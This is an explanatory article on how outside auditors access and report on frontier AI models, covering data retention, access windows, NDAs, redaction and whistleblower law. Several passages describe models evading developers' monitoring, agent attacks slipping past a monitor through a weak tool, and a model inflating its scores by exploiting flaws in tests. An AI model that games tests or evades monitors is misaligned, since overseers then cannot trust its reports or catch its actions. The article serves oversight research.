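A filter that blocks every request, harmful or not, scores 100% but is useless. A developer who knows that the auditor won't count wrongly blocked requests can move the filter toward blocking everything.

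Some test material is dangerous in itself. Questions about cyberattacks, for example, may contain details that would help an attacker. Logging this material creates more copies that could be stolen.

Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep secret and R the information that it needs from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

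P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need something the model's owner wants to hide, such as activations, and the owner may need something the evaluator wants to hide. The second conflict is often smaller than it looks. The owner needs assurance that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and protecting what they see, which does not require seeing the test questions. Reading everything evaluators do is the easiest way to get that assurance, but not the only way.

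Most proposals for secure audits protect only the developer. In the mock-data procedure from OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, for example, the developer sees each planned analysis before it runs.

Keeping tests secret from the developer raises two objections. First, outsiders cannot judge the quality of an evaluation that nobody else may see. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could check evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. Second, developers know their models best and could help. After an audit by METR (then under another name), Anthropic staff wrote in 2023 that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather the developer gave evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators spend time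 rediscovering what its staff already know. Their approach is the better default for an audit meant to check the developer's claims, since auditors can still ask for help when they are stuck.

### What developers say they keep

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked companies in a 2025 survey whether they log and retain outside evaluators' interactions with a model before its release. The two companies below that answered the question chose neither the plain yes nor the plain no on the form.

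| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Zero data retention on request, if technically feasible, which it sometimes is not for new models |
| Zhipu AI | Would ask the evaluators whether it may keep relevant records |
| xAI | Not applicable, as it reported no outside testing before release |

*Zero data retention* means that the developer deletes queries and replies once it has processed them. Under OpenAI's answer, the evaluator has to ask for it. The exception for new models matters because evaluators test those models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) repeated that the company had provided zero retention "where needed". The contract excerpts published with it treat an assessor's work product as OpenAI's confidential information. None of the excerpts specifically covers what OpenAI may do with an assessor's test questions.

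In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping queries to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for 30 days, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

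The 30-day retention rule soon hindered outside testing. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, requires zero retention from every company whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5. In July it did test another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, on unpublished puzzles. After customers also objected to the rule, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with an alternative that it said gave the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

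These rules are for customers, and an auditor's contract may differ, but Anthropic's rule includes a safeguard that would suit audits. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. An auditor with the same protection could find out whether anyone from the model-training team had looked at the tests.

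### Compromises between security and secrecy

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A third party holds the logs | Nothing, unless agreed grounds for opening them arise | Both sides have to trust the holder, and thieves have a new target |
| Metadata without content | Who connected, when, and how much data moved | File names and layer numbers can still give away the test |
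| Delayed review | Automatic alerts now, the full log after the audit | Auditors cannot safely reuse the tests |
| Zero data retention | Nothing once the query has run | Nobody can investigate a leak from the deleted content |
| Ban on training with test material | Everything | Breaches are hard to detect |

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and pass each side only what it needs. They expect developers to resist giving up that much control. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could also keep its own copy of the queries. Zero retention doesn't solve this, because an evaluator has no established way to confirm that the developer deleted anything. A hardware enclave that hides the queries from the machine's operator could solve it, but without one, both arrangements require the evaluator to trust the developer.

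Metadata is enough for many security checks. A reviewer can see that an account has moved 50 gigabytes or logged in from an unfamiliar country without reading any queries. To record the queries without revealing them, the log can store a fingerprint of each query combined with a random number, while the auditor keeps the query and the number. If a dispute arises, the auditor reveals both and anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Without the random number, the developer could guess likely queries and compare their fingerprints with the log.

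Metadata misses attacks that only the content reveals. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gives the example of a question about a weakness in a company's software, which may look innocent until the same person asks in another conversation what the company's security tools can detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews software for such cases that examines related conversations together and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The content stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the customer holds.

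OpenAI designed this for customers, but an audit could use a similar arrangement. The developer would learn that a session looked like an attempt to copy weights, without seeing the test. Auditors would have to accept software they did not write, and the developer could not examine an alert without the auditors' help. A workable contract could give the developer metadata and alerts immediately and leave the encrypted content with a third party. That party could open specific entries for a stated security reason after notifying the auditors.

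Delayed review works best for tests that auditors will use only once. If the developer receives the full log after publication, it can check the auditors' work and repair the faults they found. The delay does little to protect a question set that the auditors want to reuse the following year, because the developer will have seen the questions in the log.

A ban on training with test material puts almost no burden on the developer and belongs in every audit contract, whatever the logging arrangement. Auditors can partly enforce it by holding some questions back. Suppose they write 400 questions of similar difficulty, use half this year and save the rest for next year. If next year's model scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, they have reason to suspect the old ones reached its training data. With 200 questions in each half and a true score of about 80% on both, chance alone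 would produce a gap of more than eight percentage points only about one time in 20.

ARC Prize uses a related method, comparing scores on its published puzzles with scores on puzzles it sends only to the companies it tests. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the unpublished puzzles have leaked. It also replaces its puzzles roughly every year, because it accepts that some leakage may occur even with zero-retention agreements. Neither method would catch a developer that studied the old questions and trained its model on thousands of new ones like them.

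## Time limits on access

A time limit on access means that a stolen auditor login stops working on a known date. It also limits how much work the audit creates for the developer's staff. But auditors are already short of time. Several who tested models before release in 2025 and 2026 had about a week or less.

### Fixed, flexible and continuous access

In their September 2026 paper on audits inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. One of them, fixed access, ends on an agreed date, so both sides can plan staff and rooms around it. The date is hard to choose, though, because the auditors haven't yet seen the systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, planned two days at OpenAI in 2026 and needed six. A hard deadline can also discourage auditors from pursuing an unexpected finding.

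Flexible access ends when the auditors have met agreed criteria, such as completing a list of tests or answering each question with a stated level of confidence. The auditors and the developer may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, so the contract also needs to set a maximum period of access.

Continuous access has no planned end, but the developer can require periodic renewal. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) agree to check at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights of unreleased models, and auditors' access could follow a similar schedule. However, a renewal date lets the developer drop a critical auditor simply by letting the access lapse. To reduce this risk, access could renew automatically unless the developer gives a specific security reason in writing for ending it.

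### How access ends

A login system can give each auditor a digital pass and refuse requests once it expires. If passes last an hour and renew only during the agreed weeks, nobody has to remember to close the account. In their January 2026 paper on levels of access, Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that disable themselves among the safeguards other industries use.

Automatic expiry can interrupt a running experiment, so the contract should state whether experiments in progress may finish. The developer also has to stop any programs and revoke any access keys the auditors created, since these may keep working after the auditors' accounts close.

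When their access ends, auditors return company laptops and room passes. They can delete data on their own machines and sign a statement saying so, but backups may survive and the developer cannot easily check. Auditors who delete everything also cannot defend a finding that the developer later disputes. A third party could hold the evidence for an agreed period, and the developer should keep the tested checkpoint for at least as long so that the experiments can be repeated.

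After a breach, the developer may need to withdraw access early. Suspending one account is a reasonable response to a serious alert, since a thief may be using it. Ending the whole audit is much more drastic, and a developer could use a minor breach as an excuse to stop an awkward investigation. A fair clause would allow immediate suspension, require the developer to give a written reason within a day, and extend the access period by the time lost if the auditors did nothing wrong.

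### What a short window protects

Time limits work best against slow losses, such as the gradual copying of weights. If outgoing data is capped at one gigabyte a day, a thief who controls an auditor's account can copy 2% of a one-terabyte model in a 20-day window and 25% in 250 days.

Ending an auditor's access does not protect a training recipe the auditor has already read, so the developer depends on a duty of secrecy that outlasts the access. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, this duty lasts for two years after disclosure, or, for trade secrets, as long as they remain secret.

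A developer can limit what auditors learn by opening the most sensitive documents only late in the audit, and only if a test result gives a reason to read them. This is more precise than shortening the whole audit, which also cuts experiments that would have revealed no secrets.

### How much time auditors have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect published testing times and spot-checked the results. The table gives the main entries for 2025 and 2026. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

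| Model and release date | Auditor | Reported time | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card and METR's report, respectively |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
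| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before release | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | System card |
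| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if the system card's figure is in working days.

The table may not be representative, because many developers and auditors don't publish how long access lasted. For example, the summary of METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions and documents OpenAI provided, but not how long METR had them. Access can also last longer than the testing. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks.

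In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the longest continuous access before release as two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Five weeks is 25 working days, so xAI's figure contradicts the January finding, but it is hard to check because the company reported it itself and did not name the evaluators.

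Apollo Research had so little time with Claude Opus 4.6 that it gave no formal assessment. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

### How much time auditors need

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors in them, running them and analysing the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard describes 20 business days as often necessary for substantially novel systems. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of that period.

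Charnock and colleagues treat 20 working days as the minimum for black-box and grey-box tests and recommend more for white-box access. They argue that auditors with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests. Their argument is plausible, but the Code gives 20 working days as an example, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test.

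How much auditors can do in a given number of days also depends on how many of them there are. For example, the 160 person-hours in the first round of the sandbagging game would take one person 20 eight-hour days, or four people five days. An access agreement should therefore specify staff and computing power along with dates.

Auditors could not answer every question with more days of ordinary querying. METR warns that future models might appear better behaved because they have learned to evade the developer's monitoring. Checking this requires deep access to internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

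For such questions, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers keep introducing new models internally and changing what those models may do, so a finding about their monitoring can soon be outdated. Auditors who stay can check whether a repair still works after the next change, and they do not have to relearn the systems for each audit. However, continuous assessment permanently occupies scarce auditors, who may grow too close to the company. Where it is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of flexible length.

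### A 20-day audit and a 10-day audit

Suppose four auditors want to know whether a model's activations reveal when it lies. The numbers of working days below are illustrative.

| Stage | 20-day window | 10-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up: logins, devices and a check that the interface returns correct values | 3 | 2 |
| Learning the developer's tools | 3 | 2 |
| Baseline tests: training a lie detector and trying it on known lies | 6 | 4 |
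| Following up surprises | 5 | 0 |
| Developer's review for secrets and factual errors | 3 | 2 |

Halving the window cuts the time for tests and follow-up by almost two-thirds, from 11 days to four, because the other stages cannot shrink as much.

The baseline tests might show that the detector misses lies about the model's own abilities. In the longer audit, the auditors would learn this by day 12 and have five days to read the missed cases, try other layers and fine-tune a copy of the model to look for a hidden ability. In the shorter audit, they would learn it on day 8, with only the review left, so they could report that the detector missed these lies but could not explain why.

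First results can also be badly wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

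A rushed audit can also underestimate a model's capabilities, because auditors who have to stop early can report only a lower bound. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

The parties can recover most of the lost testing time by moving other work outside the access window. If the developer prepares the accounts in advance, the auditors practise on a mock model and the review takes place afterwards, all ten days are available for testing. That is only one day fewer than the 11 testing days in the longer schedule, and the auditors have access to the real model for half as long. The contract should give them brief further access if the review leads to a dispute over a result.

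Deeper access can save time too. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer 1% of the time. An auditor who sees only outputs, and wants an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, needs this many replies:

0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 2,500

Access to output probabilities can save an auditor time, because a single query is enough to learn how often the model would give a particular one-token answer. Training records, however, take time to read. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that deeper model access can partly make up for a short access window, but that extensive documents lose much of their value in one.

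### Release dates and later checkpoints

Waiting 20 working days for an audit after a model is finished delays its release by four weeks. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap between Anthropic's releases at about a month or two, so the delay could take up from half to nearly all of that gap. The review also objects that a few days is not enough for outside testers.

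Auditors can avoid much of the delay by starting on an earlier checkpoint while training continues. But the developer may change the model substantially before release, which could introduce new faults, so the auditors need time to repeat their tests on the final version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how outside evaluators tested different iterations of the model and how their results contributed to the launch decision.

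A practical compromise is for auditors to do the exploratory work on an early checkpoint, then spend two or three days running the most informative tests on the release candidate. If the results differ sharply between the two, the auditors should get more time before launch. Testing after release doesn't delay the launch, but as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, it comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

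### Standing access with narrow permissions

Continuous access sounds riskier than a short visit, but that depends on how much the auditors can open each day. Suppose an audit covers ten internal systems, and count one system open to one auditor for one day as one unit of exposure. An annual visit with broad access could then compare with a permanent team as follows:

Annual visit: 4 auditors × 20 days × 10 systems = 800

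Permanent team: 2 auditors × 250 days × 1 system = 500

Suppose an annual audit team can access ten systems for 20 days, while a permanent team can access one system at a time over 250 days. A thief with a stolen login could reach all ten systems during the annual audit, but only one at a time with a login from the permanent team. The permanent team's login would give the thief more days to try, however, and its auditors may work through all ten systems during the year and remember what they saw. Permanent access to one system at a time is therefore safer for things that take a long time to copy, such as weights, but can be worse for secrets that people can memorise.

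The advantage disappears if old permissions stay open. Two auditors who kept access to all ten systems all year would have an exposure of 5,000 units. Each permission should therefore expire at the end of the day unless the auditor renews it.

Narrow permissions can also stop auditors from investigating an unexpected finding. To prevent this, the developer could approve a list of systems in advance and let the auditors open any of them for a day without asking, with each use logged. For any other request, Charnock and colleagues recommend granting access unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares it with the auditors.

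When auditors check monitoring and other internal practices that change often, this arrangement is probably safer than repeated broad visits, and it gives them more current information. A fixed window is enough for a well-defined test of a single model. In either case, the developer can exclude training recipes from the daily permissions and open them only in short sessions that it approves separately.

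## Confidentiality duties and control over publication

After an auditor's access ends, the developer has to rely on the auditor's promise not to disclose what they remember. The auditor usually makes that promise in a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that restricts what someone may do with information they receive. The same contract often limits what the auditor can publish, so a clause meant to protect a training recipe can also prevent the auditor from making a safety fault public.

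### What the agreement contains

The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 show how one AI developer words such an agreement. They appear to come from more than one contract, so a given assessor may not have agreed to all of the terms.

| Clause | Terms in OpenAI's excerpts |
|---|---|
| What counts as confidential | Anything about OpenAI's business, products or technology that the assessor gains access to; the assessor's own work product; the terms of the agreement |
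| Permitted use | Only the work for OpenAI, apart from non-commercial research that OpenAI approves before publication |
| Exceptions | Information that is public, that the assessor already had, or that someone else lawfully supplied |
| Duration | Two years after disclosure, or for trade secrets as long as they remain secret |
| Legal demands | The assessor may comply, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding |
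| Return of material | Not in the excerpts |
| Penalties | Not in the excerpts |

An assessor's work product is whatever the assessor creates during the job, such as test results and draft findings. If this work product counts as confidential, auditors have to keep secret any faults they discover at the company they are auditing. A definition of confidential information written for audits could instead list what would help a thief or a competitor: weights, code, training methods, security arrangements and users' data. It would also have to cover unlabelled information that is obviously secret, because auditors may overhear it in a developer's offices.

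The excerpts include a clause that makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. If a developer enforces that clause, readers of an audit report cannot find out what the auditors were not allowed to write. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts.

The limit on permitted use is a problem for auditors who work for several developers. Suppose an auditor finds that changing one setting hides AI agents' activity from developer A's monitoring. Checking developer B for the same weakness would then use A's information for B's benefit. A contract can let auditors reuse general lessons about types of fault while keeping the details of A's system secret.

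If an auditor breaks an NDA, the developer can ask a court for compensation and for an order against further disclosure. Some contracts fix the compensation in advance, which US courts generally accept if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the loss and reject if it is a punishment. The loss from a leaked training method could exceed everything a small non-profit owns, so a large fixed sum gives the developer little extra compensation. But it can make auditors cut a passage whenever they are unsure whether the NDA covers it.

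Charnock and colleagues suggest a *safe harbour*, a promise by the developer not to sue auditors for good-faith work that keeps to the agreed scope and methods. It is difficult to define these limits precisely enough for auditors to know in advance whether a particular test is protected.

### Trade secrets and the right to report

A developer can also sue under trade secret law, which applies even to people who signed nothing. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and an EU directive, both from 2016, similarly define a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Developers insist on NDAs partly because of the third condition, since a company that showed its training recipe to outsiders without one might lose the protection. A US court can order the offender to stop and to pay for the owner's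 loss, and can triple the award if the theft was wilful and malicious.

An unfavourable safety finding fits this definition less well than a training recipe does. Competitors gain much less from learning that another company's monitoring missed some attacks, and the developer mostly wants to hide that to protect its reputation. Such a finding would probably not qualify as a trade secret unless it also revealed how the system works. The NDA is therefore the main legal obstacle to publishing it, and under OpenAI's two-year term it would eventually expire.

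Several laws limit what NDAs and trade secret claims can suppress.

| Law | Who can use it | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, in a sealed filing | A suspected violation of the law |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
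| EU trade secrets directive | Anyone | No fixed list | Misconduct or illegal activity, if the person acted to protect the general public interest |
| EU whistleblower directive (2019) | Workers, including contractors and their staff | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in some cases | Breaches of EU law in listed areas |

The US immunity covers outside auditors as well as employees. It protects them from liability under trade secret law but does not mention claims for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot claim the extra damages or its legal fees from the person who signed the contract.

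Under SB 53, developers may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making these reports, or retaliate against those who do. The law probably does not protect auditors who work for an outside organisation such as METR. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Reporting a breach of SB 53 itself may be easier. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If auditors find that a safeguard against such a risk does not work as the company has publicly claimed, an employee on the safety team could have grounds to report this to the attorney general.

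Neither US law in the table protects people who go to the press. Under the EU whistleblower directive, people can go public if they reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An auditor with the same evidence may therefore be free to publish it in Europe but not in California.

### When a court or regulator demands the evidence

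An NDA cannot override a court order. Charnock and colleagues recommend that both sides agree before the audit on how to handle demands for disclosure. The auditor would notify the developer of any demand, unless the law forbids it, and would ask for confidential treatment or a protective order like those used in patent cases.

The Capital One case shows why developers cannot count on keeping an audit report out of court. The bank said its lawyers had commissioned a security consultant's report on its data breach to prepare for lawsuits, which can allow a company to withhold a document from the other side. In 2020 the court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had already hired the consultant for similar work before the breach, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators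 and its accountant. A safety audit report would be even harder to withhold, since auditors write it to inform the company and often the public.

Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to demands for disclosure in lawsuits once a developer shares them with auditors. The added risk is smaller for ordinary business documents, because a court could already order the developer to produce them, although the auditors' notes give opposing lawyers something new to request. Legal advice is the more serious problem, since a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders usually loses the right to withhold it. Developers can avoid this by leaving legal advice out of the audit.

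Regulators may learn of an audit finding through the developer even if it never appears in a published report. Under SB 53, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

### Between the finding and the report

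*Advance review* lets the developer read a draft and point out factual errors and secrets. It is useful because auditors can misread an unfamiliar system. OpenAI also requires its written approval. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI reviewed them, so the requirement has not stopped publication in practice. But a company with a right of approval can block a report by not answering, unless there is a deadline. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, normally gives them seven to 30 days to comment on a draft and prints their comments with the report. Charnock and colleagues also want to limit the time developers have to respond and to publish unresolved disagreements next to the findings.

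Giving companies *time to fix a flaw* before publishing it is standard in computer security, because attackers can use a published flaw until it is fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a company fixes the flaw in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire.

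With a 90-day disclosure delay, a company that releases a model every month or two could release up to three before the public learned of a flaw. A shorter delay may be enough for a fault in a monitoring system, which engineers can often correct quickly. A fault in the model itself may have no complete fix, so the delay should end on a fixed date whether or not the repair works. Auditors could follow Project Zero and announce immediately that they have found a serious problem, then explain it later.

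*Bans on discussing unreleased models* protect product plans, but they can cover much of what an audit finds. OpenAI's excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models, and anything the assessor discovers by using them, as confidential. The definition includes "versions and snapshots" of a model. One excerpt lifts this restriction for non-commercial research on the public version, but expressly keeps it for results from other versions.

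Suppose an auditor tests an early checkpoint in March and the developer releases a slightly different one in April. The auditor would still need OpenAI's approval to publish the March results after the launch. The same would apply to tests on a copy with weaker safeguards and to models that a company uses only internally. A better clause would lift the approval requirement when the developer releases any version of the model or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first. The time limit matters for internal models, which a developer may never release.

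Some material should stay private even if the developer does not object to publishing it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and make their work repeatable where feasible. UK AISI, the UK's testing institute, says this position is compatible with "selective disclosure". For example, evaluators would withhold test questions about weapons or cyberattacks.

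### How a redaction can remove the evidence

A *redaction right* lets the developer have material removed from a report. The table shows an invented finding about a monitoring system meant to catch misbehaving AI agents, followed by two redacted versions.

| Version | What readers see |
|---|---|
| Full text | The monitor caught 188 of 200 planted attacks through the main coding tool, but only 3 of 50 through the old file tool, which carries 40% of agent activity. It catches most attacks but needs improvement. |
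| Broad redaction | (Two passages removed.) The monitor catches most attacks but needs improvement. |
| Narrow redaction | The monitor caught 188 of 200 planted attacks through one tool, but only 3 of 50 through another (name removed for security reasons), which carries 40% of agent activity. It catches most attacks but needs improvement. |

The conclusion is the same in all three versions, and it is technically correct. If real attacks were spread across the tools in the same way as ordinary activity, the share caught would be:

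0.6 × 188/200 + 0.4 × 3/50 ≈ 59%

But a reader who had the numbers would probably reject the mild wording, because an agent that used only the old tool would escape detection 94% of the time. With the broad redaction, readers cannot tell whether "most" means 51% or 99%, and they cannot see that the failures are concentrated in one place. The developer could even quote the remaining sentence as an independent endorsement.

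The narrow redaction removes the one detail that would help an attacker choose the weak route. The auditors could publish that detail once the developer has repaired the monitor.

### General and narrow redaction rights

A general right lets the developer remove anything that was not already public from what the auditors publish. This is easy to apply and gives the developer strong protection, but it also lets the developer remove almost everything worth learning from an audit. OpenAI had roughly this right in the 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, except that it did not cover an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

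A narrow redaction right lets a developer remove material from an audit report only for listed reasons. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove material only if it is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Developers could not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits.

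The phrase "commercially sensitive" could undo much of this, because a bad result may drive customers away, which makes it sensitive in that sense. One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the developer would remove the same passage if the result had been good. In the invented example, the developer would publish that its monitor caught 49 of 50 attacks through the second tool, so it should not be able to remove the figure of three. The tool's name is a harder case, because publishing it helps attackers only when the defence fails. Delaying publication in such cases protects the developer without hiding the fault permanently.

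Someone also has to decide disputes over what can be published. If the developer decides, it can turn a narrow right to block publication into a general one. If the auditors decide, they may publish something dangerous because they don't understand the developer's security. A lawyer or engineer whom both sides chose before the audit could read the disputed passage under an NDA and rule within a few days.

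Auditors can limit the damage from a redaction by telling readers about it. A notice that marks each gap and gives the reason is more informative than a general statement that the developer removed material. Charnock and colleagues also want auditors to state whether a redaction is *material*, meaning that it affects the report's conclusions. In the invented example, the auditors could write that the removed passages contained the main evidence for the conclusion and described a more serious weakness than the remaining text suggests. The developer would then have less to gain from removing them.

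METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies in 2026. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

Under SB 53, developers publishing their own safety documents may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules do not apply to auditors' reports, but an audit contract could copy them almost word for word.

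### Proposals for what becomes public

By September 2026, several AI companies had promised to admit outside auditors, and people had begun to debate what those auditors could publish. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Even if an auditor had complete access, a company with a general right to redact the findings could leave the public with nothing to check.

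| Proposal | What becomes public | Developer's influence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's principles | Findings, after time for repairs | May request redactions |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Methods, findings, type of access and terms of the evaluation | None over the wording, since evaluators keep full editorial control |
| Charnock and colleagues | A detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer's plan for acting on it | May correct errors and redact for narrow reasons |

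OpenAI's 2025 contracts required the company to approve the text. Its principles would be an improvement because they have OpenAI request redactions instead, which an auditor could refuse. However, the principles are not binding until they are written into a contract.

As Constantin reports, the document also defines a *safety claim* as a specific assertion about a model's safety that can be tested against evidence. The developer should state the risks and conditions the claim covers, along with the claim's assumptions and limits. A *safety case* combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether its staff followed the conditions.

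These definitions could make redactions easier to judge. If the developer has publicly claimed that its monitor catches at least 90% of attacks through every tool, and auditors find a tool for which it catches fewer, they can report that the claim is false without naming the tool. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its proposal on this idea, recommending public reports that confirm or refute developers' claims. The approach works less well when the developer words its claims vaguely or makes none about the part of the system that fails, so auditors should remain free to publish faults that contradict no claim.

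In the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, the signatories asked companies for editorial control and for permission to publish how evaluators' conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. When the evidence has to stay secret, this would warn readers that people who have seen it disagree.

Evaluators have begun to adopt the forum's earlier standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), and SecureBio applies practices that expand on it in every model assessment. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. This objection also applies to editorial control, because an auditor who has the right to refuse a redaction may still accept it in order to be invited back.

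Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, make the most detailed proposal. They compare four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the audit took place, a summary, and a detailed report with methods and evidence. A bare statement could mislead people into thinking the company passed. A summary is easier to check for secrets, but readers cannot judge the reasoning behind it. Charnock and colleagues choose the detailed report, and want the developer to publish which of the audit's recommendations it will adopt and later report its progress.

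They acknowledge drawbacks to their proposal, since detailed reports contain more secrets, take longer to negotiate and may make companies less willing to volunteer for audits. They suggest that auditors send a largely unredacted report to a government body when a developer does not resolve a particularly serious problem. This would get the evidence to someone with power to act, but the public would still have to trust that body's judgement.

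### The dismissals at OpenAI

An audit also depends on what the developer's employees feel free to tell the auditors. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

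OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or how.

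The former employees gave a different account in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

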